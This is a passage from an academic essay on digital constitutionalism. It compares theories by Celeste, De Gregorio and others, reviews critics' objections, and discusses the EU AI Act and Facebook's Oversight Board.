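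Courts also have limits. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the Court of Justice considered how far Facebook could be required to remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory, and ruled out a general duty to monitor. But, as De Gregorio points out, the e-Commerce Directive left procedures and remedies largely to the member states, so users still lacked a common set of rights across the EU. A judgment in one dispute could not create those rights. Grozdanovski associates Pollicino with judicial protection and praises De Gregorio for looking beyond it. On De Gregorio's own account, though, the later legislation built on the judges' earlier rulings.

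| | What the term refers to | Whose power | Main instruments | Role of courts | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | A group of documents | States; companies explicitly from 2018 | Internet bills of rights | Marginal | Worldwide |
| Celeste | Values that guide legal responses | States and companies | Any norm with a constitutional function | One source of norms among many | Worldwide |
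| De Gregorio | Constitutional approaches to technology; also the EU's current phase | Mainly platforms, but also states | The EU Charter, case law and legislation | Led the middle phase | Mainly the EU |
| Pollicino | A possible result of judicial protection | States and companies | Case law on fundamental rights | Central | Mainly Europe |

### Four approaches

In his 2025 chapter, Celeste sorts the field by the kinds of norms that scholars study. The traditional approach deals with constitutions, other constitutional acts and court decisions that interpret them. Scholars who take the "functional and legal" approach look at ordinary law that serves constitutional functions, as Fitzgerald and Suzor did with private law. The "functional and socio-legal" approach extends to norms outside the state's legal system, such as platform rules and civil society charters. The holistic approach covers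 all of these and treats them as complementary.

Celeste places De Gregorio and Pollicino in the traditional group and Redeker in the socio-legal one. He lists some of his own work there too, but presents his general theory as holistic. This arrangement makes his theory appear to contain all the others, as intended, but it fits De Gregorio less well. The General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act are ordinary EU legislation, so by Celeste's own criterion De Gregorio belongs at least partly in the functional and legal group. De Gregorio also discusses platforms' terms of service and calls the analysis of Internet bills of rights a possible first step.

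Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller divided the field differently in 2022. Celeste reports that they put Pollicino among those who study how constitutional protections are changing. They put De Gregorio with Suzor, among writers who use digital constitutionalism as a framework for both state and non-state ways of governing technology. Celeste notes that his own traditional group overlaps with the one containing Pollicino, but does not mention that De Gregorio is in a different group.

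Pereira and Keller also group Celeste's 2019 article with the work of Redeker, Gill and Gasser, among studies that treat digital constitutionalism as the emergence of new declarations and norms. Celeste had tried to break this association by separating the values from the documents. Pereira and Keller may not have been persuaded by his distinction, or may not have noticed it.

De Gregorio himself offered a broader scheme in a 2023 paper with Francisco de Abreu Duarte and Angelo Golia. They distinguished a liberal perspective concerned with protecting freedom from public power, a societal one concerned with rules that private actors make, and a global one concerned with how different legal orders interact. They present these perspectives as compatible layers. The paper makes "traditional" a poor label for De Gregorio's thinking as a whole, though it doesn't prove that his 2022 book is holistic.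 The label fits Pollicino much better.

### The AI Act as a test case

These theories can classify the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, differently. The Act bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes duties on suppliers and users of systems that pose a high risk to people. Some of its rules bind public authorities as well as companies.

In 2021, the philosopher Luciano Floridi had already included the proposed Act in a "hexagram" of six EU laws. Celeste cites this list as an example of the functional and legal approach, because Floridi attributes a constitutional role to ordinary legislation. In Celeste's own terms, the Act is presumably a normative counteraction and part of the constitutionalisation of the digital environment, but not digital constitutionalism itself.

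In December 2022, while EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, De Gregorio mentioned it as an example of "digital protectionism", by which states try to close their borders to outside influence. The Act also seems to have an obvious place in his history, since it followed the Digital Services Act and also aims to protect fundamental rights. The two descriptions are compatible, because a law can protect rights and also defend a region's control over its market.

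The others' likely treatment of the Act is less certain. On Pollicino's approach, the Act would matter most when judges interpret it in the light of the Charter. Gill and colleagues would probably exclude it from their collection because it regulates one technology and does not offer a comprehensive set of rights for the Internet. Its legal form would not be an obstacle, since they accepted proposed legislation. The EU's 2022 declaration on digital rights and principles would fit much better.

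De Gregorio's idea of delegated power also applies to the Act, although this too is an inference. Many suppliers of high-risk systems are allowed to check for themselves whether they meet its requirements. The Act therefore limits private power while giving companies some responsibility for deciding how those limits apply. Celeste's map would show that the EU had responded to a threat to rights, but not that part of the response depends on the companies it is meant to restrain.

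## What do critics object to, and how well does Celeste answer?

Celeste replied to his critics in the 2025 chapter that also sorts the field into four approaches. He deals well with misreadings of his theory, but less well with doubts about the constitutional values it takes for granted.

### A loose concept

In their 2022 article, subtitled "Contradictions of a Loose Concept", Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller call digital constitutionalism "a diffuse concept, with weak epistemic value", meaning that the term does little to help anyone understand the subject. They find that some of its uses contradict each other and others are redundant.

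Pereira and Keller also worry that if scholars call the rules of private platforms constitutional, the label could make those rules seem legitimate even if they restrain nobody. The label had a similar effect in the twentieth century, when authoritarian regimes adopted written constitutions to look lawful, though the texts did not limit their power. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori called such texts "facade constitutions".

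Celeste accepts that the literature is disorderly. He opens the chapter by recounting how, in August 2023, he asked ChatGPT to define digital constitutionalism and got a confident definition with ten "key elements". When he then asked what digital constitutionalism was, it replied that the term had no widely recognised definition.

Celeste argues that theories of digital constitutionalism vary because the subject is complex and many disciplines study it. Scholars have never agreed on one definition of "constitution" or "constitutionalism" either. He asks supporters and critics to state which approach they have in mind.

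Researchers study courts, charters and contracts because the subject is complex, but that complexity doesn't justify using the same term for a set of values, a group of documents and a period of EU history. Celeste set out in 2019 to end this confusion, yet he now suggests that a single definition "might even stifle" the academic conversation. He concedes more than he needs to, since his own definition is reasonably clear and he could have answered that most of the confusion lies outside it.

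Yilma, a founding member of a research group called the Digital Constitutionalism Network, traces some of the disorder to the Internet bills of rights themselves. Campaigners tend to write them after a scandal or a threatening draft law, and then attention fades. In 2014 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, called for a digital Magna Carta. His call led to the 2019 "Contract for the Web", a set of nine principles that has since attracted little notice.

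Yilma also criticizes scholars who stretch the term "digital constitutionalism" to cover EU legislation and case law. For him, the term means the movement for Internet bills of rights, and the legislation and case law are results of that movement. Celeste agrees that legislation is a result of digital constitutionalism, but he considers the Internet bills of rights to be results too. He would therefore have to abandon his definition to use the term as Yilma proposes.

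### Whose ideology?

Angelo Golia, a legal scholar at the University of Trento who has written with Teubner, likes that Celeste separates values from their implementation. But in *Critique of digital constitutionalism* (2023), Golia calls Celeste's notion of ideology "sanitized", because defining ideology as a "structured set of values and ideals" leaves out what ideologies do to people.

Golia draws on the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who argued that institutions turn people into particular kinds of subjects by addressing them as such. When a platform asks someone to click "I agree", for example, it treats them as a free and informed party to a contract, however little they know about the terms. Golia redefines digital constitutionalism as the constitutional discourse that studies and helps shape how people relate to their actual conditions of life through digital technology.

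Golia's article opens with *Lloyd v Google*, a case that shows why this might matter. A former director of a consumer watchdog sued Google on behalf of more than four million people in England and Wales, alleging that it had used their data without consent in 2011 and 2012. The UK Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. It held that "loss of control" of data alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, so each person would have to show how Google had used their data and what damage resulted.

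Golia argues that the judgment reaffirms assumptions of liberal constitutionalism that few people question. One is that rights belong to separate individuals, who defend them one at a time. If contemporary constitutionalism includes this assumption, a theory that adapts contemporary constitutionalism will apply the assumption in a setting where companies can spread a small harm over millions of people.

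Celeste replies that his ideology has "a clear ideological positioning" and leaves "the DNA of contemporary constitutionalism" intact. This may satisfy readers who thought he had no political position, but it doesn't answer Golia, who objects to part of contemporary constitutionalism itself. But Golia's alternative makes the concept much broader. He wants it to become "the constitutional theory of the digital age" and to bring in research on data, algorithms and political economy, which would do little to reassure Pereira and Keller.

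Yilma objects to calling digital constitutionalism an ideology. He asks whose ideology it is, and whether it aims to change how states and companies behave. He thinks the word suggests a permanence and cohesion that the charters lack. The word also helps critics who suspect that digital constitutionalism is the ideology of technology companies. He prefers "discourse", in the ordinary sense of a discussion or debate. The debate is unfinished, and its many participants express aspirations that take effect slowly, if at all.

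Yilma's term, "discourse", describes the charters better than "ideology". But Celeste applies "ideology" to the values behind the charters, which scattered documents can share. Yilma's term also depends on those values, because a debate about technology becomes constitutional only when it concerns things like rights and limits on power.

Yilma is still right to ask whose ideology digital constitutionalism is. Celeste attributes its values to the constitutional tradition in general, so it is unclear who has to hold them. When he summarises his book in *Autour de l'ouvrage d'Edoardo Celeste, « Digital Constitutionalism »* (Celeste, Marketou and Tusseau), a published round table, he describes digital constitutionalism slightly differently, as a *mouvement de pensée* (movement of thought), which at least implies that some people hold these ideas.

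### Was there an equilibrium to restore?

Golia also objects that Celeste's talk of counteractions makes the problems look new. In his view, constitutionalism before the Internet was never in equilibrium and only appeared to be. Private organisations could already harm people in ways that constitutional law barely addressed. He mentions pharmaceutical research, which companies can organise in ways that let manipulated data damage patients' health.

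Celeste answers with his 2025 version of equilibrium, which he defines as the match between norms and problems. He says he did not mean a "constitutional heaven", and that the answers constitutional law once gave were "normative – but not necessarily factual". He presents this as a clarification, but it changes the concept. Under the 2025 version, unlike the 2019 one, a state with excellent laws against torture could be in equilibrium even if its police tortured suspects.

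The new version deals with the charge of nostalgia, but only with part of Golia's objection. Norms on private power often did not exist, as American cases about protest in shopping malls showed long before Facebook. Celeste could reply that labour law and anti-discrimination law supplied some of them, since his theory includes ordinary law that has a constitutional function. The difference would then be one of degree, with norms that already fitted poorly coming to fit worse. This is probably true, and it gives people sufficient reason to write new norms, but "restoring" an equilibrium is a misleading name for doing so.

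### Facebook's constitution

Facebook once called its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities", and between 2009 and 2012 it experimented with letting users vote on them. It later created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on the hardest content disputes. Some people compare the board to a supreme court.

Róisín Costello argued in 2023 that such arrangements are not constitutional. According to Yilma's summary, she sets four minimum conditions for constitutionalism:

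- structural constraints on power;
- binding rules;
- clear, accessible and non-arbitrary enforcement;
- observance of fundamental rights.

Costello finds that platforms' own rules meet only the last condition. Even this seems generous, unless she means that the rules recognise rights on paper. She would drop the term "digital constitutionalism" and call the rules "private policy".

Facebook's user vote supports her view. The company promised to treat a result as binding only if 30 per cent of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 669,000 of roughly a billion users voted. Almost nine in ten opposed the proposed changes, which included abolishing the vote itself, but Facebook adopted them because turnout was far below the threshold.

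Celeste mentions only that Facebook "once announced its willingness" to let users vote, which he says would have been "a step forward" if the company had kept its promise. But Facebook did hold votes, and it followed its own rules when it ignored the last result. It had set a condition that users were very unlikely to meet, and it kept the power to end the voting system.

The Oversight Board is a harder case for Costello. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has undertaken to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless this would break the law, so the rulings bind Meta to some extent. Golia sees the Board as a chance to open a profit-driven company to demands from society. Celeste is more guarded and describes the Board as "still subject to the control of the platform".

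Pereira and Keller worry that constitutional language could strengthen platforms by making their power look legitimate. Celeste replies that companies use this language partly to market themselves, while scholars who compare companies with constitutional states are measuring how far the companies fall short, which does not imply approval.

This is a good reply, and Celeste's earlier finding that platforms' terms of service do not currently play a constitutional role supports it. Costello's argument also needs a standard, since she judges platforms against constitutional conditions.

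However, the reply fits poorly with another part of the chapter, where Celeste lists company rules among the constitutional counteractions that emerge outside the state. Facebook's terms are at least as much an example of the imbalance of power as a counteraction to it, because Facebook wrote them and could rewrite them. Listing them as a counteraction gives the company credit before anyone has measured their effect.

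Classifying norms by their aims does not help Celeste here, because critics doubt the companies' aims and he has already conceded that those aims are partly marketing. He could avoid this problem by counting company rules as counteractions only when they actually restrain the company. The user vote would then not count, and it would be debatable whether the Oversight Board does.

Celeste also points out that critics raised the same objections to earlier theories of constitutionalism beyond the state, and he calls the present dispute a "new battlefield of old enemies". This doesn't answer the objections, since an old objection may still be correct. Yilma makes the better reply that critics who concentrate on Facebook overlook most of the movement, because civil society groups proposed more than two-thirds of the Internet bills of rights in the survey by Redeker and colleagues. But this reply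 defends only the bills of rights, not the company rules that Celeste places beside them.

### The power that law built

The chapter does not discuss Terzis. Celeste gives much the same replies in a French article, *Constitutionnalisme numérique* (Céleste, 2025), and says there that he considers only work published before August 2023. Terzis's article came out in 2024.

Terzis gives recent examples to support his claim that law helped to cause the present crisis. The European Commission approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick, an advertising company, and the General Data Protection Regulation accepts direct marketing as a possible reason for processing personal data. He also denies that users resemble citizens, because they can accept or refuse a platform's terms but cannot negotiate them. They may argue about whether a cookie banner is lawful, but they don't get to decide whether a business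 is built on tracking them.

Finally, Terzis objects to the phrase "constitutional moment", which the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman used for periods when a popular movement forces a new problem to the centre of politics. He thinks the phrase makes corporate power look like a sudden effect of the Internet. He argues that states and corporations have built up that power together since at least the nineteenth century.

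Yilma notes that Terzis draws mainly on De Gregorio, but Celeste is open to the same criticism because he describes the charters in the round table as part of a broader "constitutional moment" that began with the digital revolution. The objection about users applies less to him, because most of the charters he discusses come from campaigners outside the platforms, who act much as citizens do when they demand a new law.

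Terzis's examples also leave some room for Celeste's project. The Commission could have blocked the DoubleClick purchase instead of approving it, and constitutional values might have given it a reason to. But someone who took the history seriously would start by asking what the law of mergers, contracts and data had already given the companies, whereas Celeste starts with the technology and asks which norms are missing.

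### The round table

The round table took place at a conference in Créteil, near Paris, in November 2023. The published version begins with Celeste's summary of his book, followed by two critiques, and includes no reply from him.

Afroditi Marketou, who teaches public law in Créteil, makes an argument close to Terzis's. She argues that companies built their power with legal tools such as contracts, patents, trade secrets and immunity for intermediaries, and she doubts that a constitution for the Internet could undo it. She would rather use equally specific legal tools against the companies, such as the employment relationship in the EU directive on platform work and the duties of diligence in the Digital Services Act. Celeste could accept both as ordinary law with a constitutional function, but Marketou did not need his theory to identify them.

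Marketou also questions Celeste's view that the charters' lack of legal force is an advantage because it lets more people take part and experiment. She wonders whether the ideal constitution for the Internet would then have no force at all. In her view, a theorist who treats every use of constitutional language as constitutionalisation can no longer criticise the people using it. This undermines Celeste's reply about Facebook, since a standard is useful only if some things fail to meet it.

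She adds that those who hold power over the Internet ignore the charters in practice. Yilma has some evidence to the contrary. In 2016 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights took note of the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, and the Commission's own 2019 declaration covered encryption, a frequent theme of the charters. Taking note of a charter involves little commitment, but it shows that an official body had read it, which the charter's constitutional style could not show.

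Guillaume Tusseau, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks Celeste's book neglects the separation of powers. A platform writes its rules, enforces them and decides disputes about them, and constitutions exist partly to prevent one body from doing all three. This is a gap in the book more than in the theory, because Celeste's definition includes the balancing of powers.

Tusseau suggests that constitutionalism helped cause the problem. Because the First Amendment limits American governments' power to censor speech, platforms became largely free to decide what people may say on them. He worries that a 2020 decision by the French Conseil constitutionnel on a law against online hatred might similarly protect people from the state but leave them subject to the power of companies. The French example is weaker than he suggests, because the law would have made platforms judge very quickly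 whether posts were illegal, and the court feared that they would remove lawful ones.

The American example is harder for Celeste. Freedom of expression is one of the values he wants to adapt to the digital society, and platforms rely on it when legislators try to restrain them. A user whose post has disappeared can appeal to the same freedom. As with the French downloading law, Celeste's theory does not indicate which claim should prevail.
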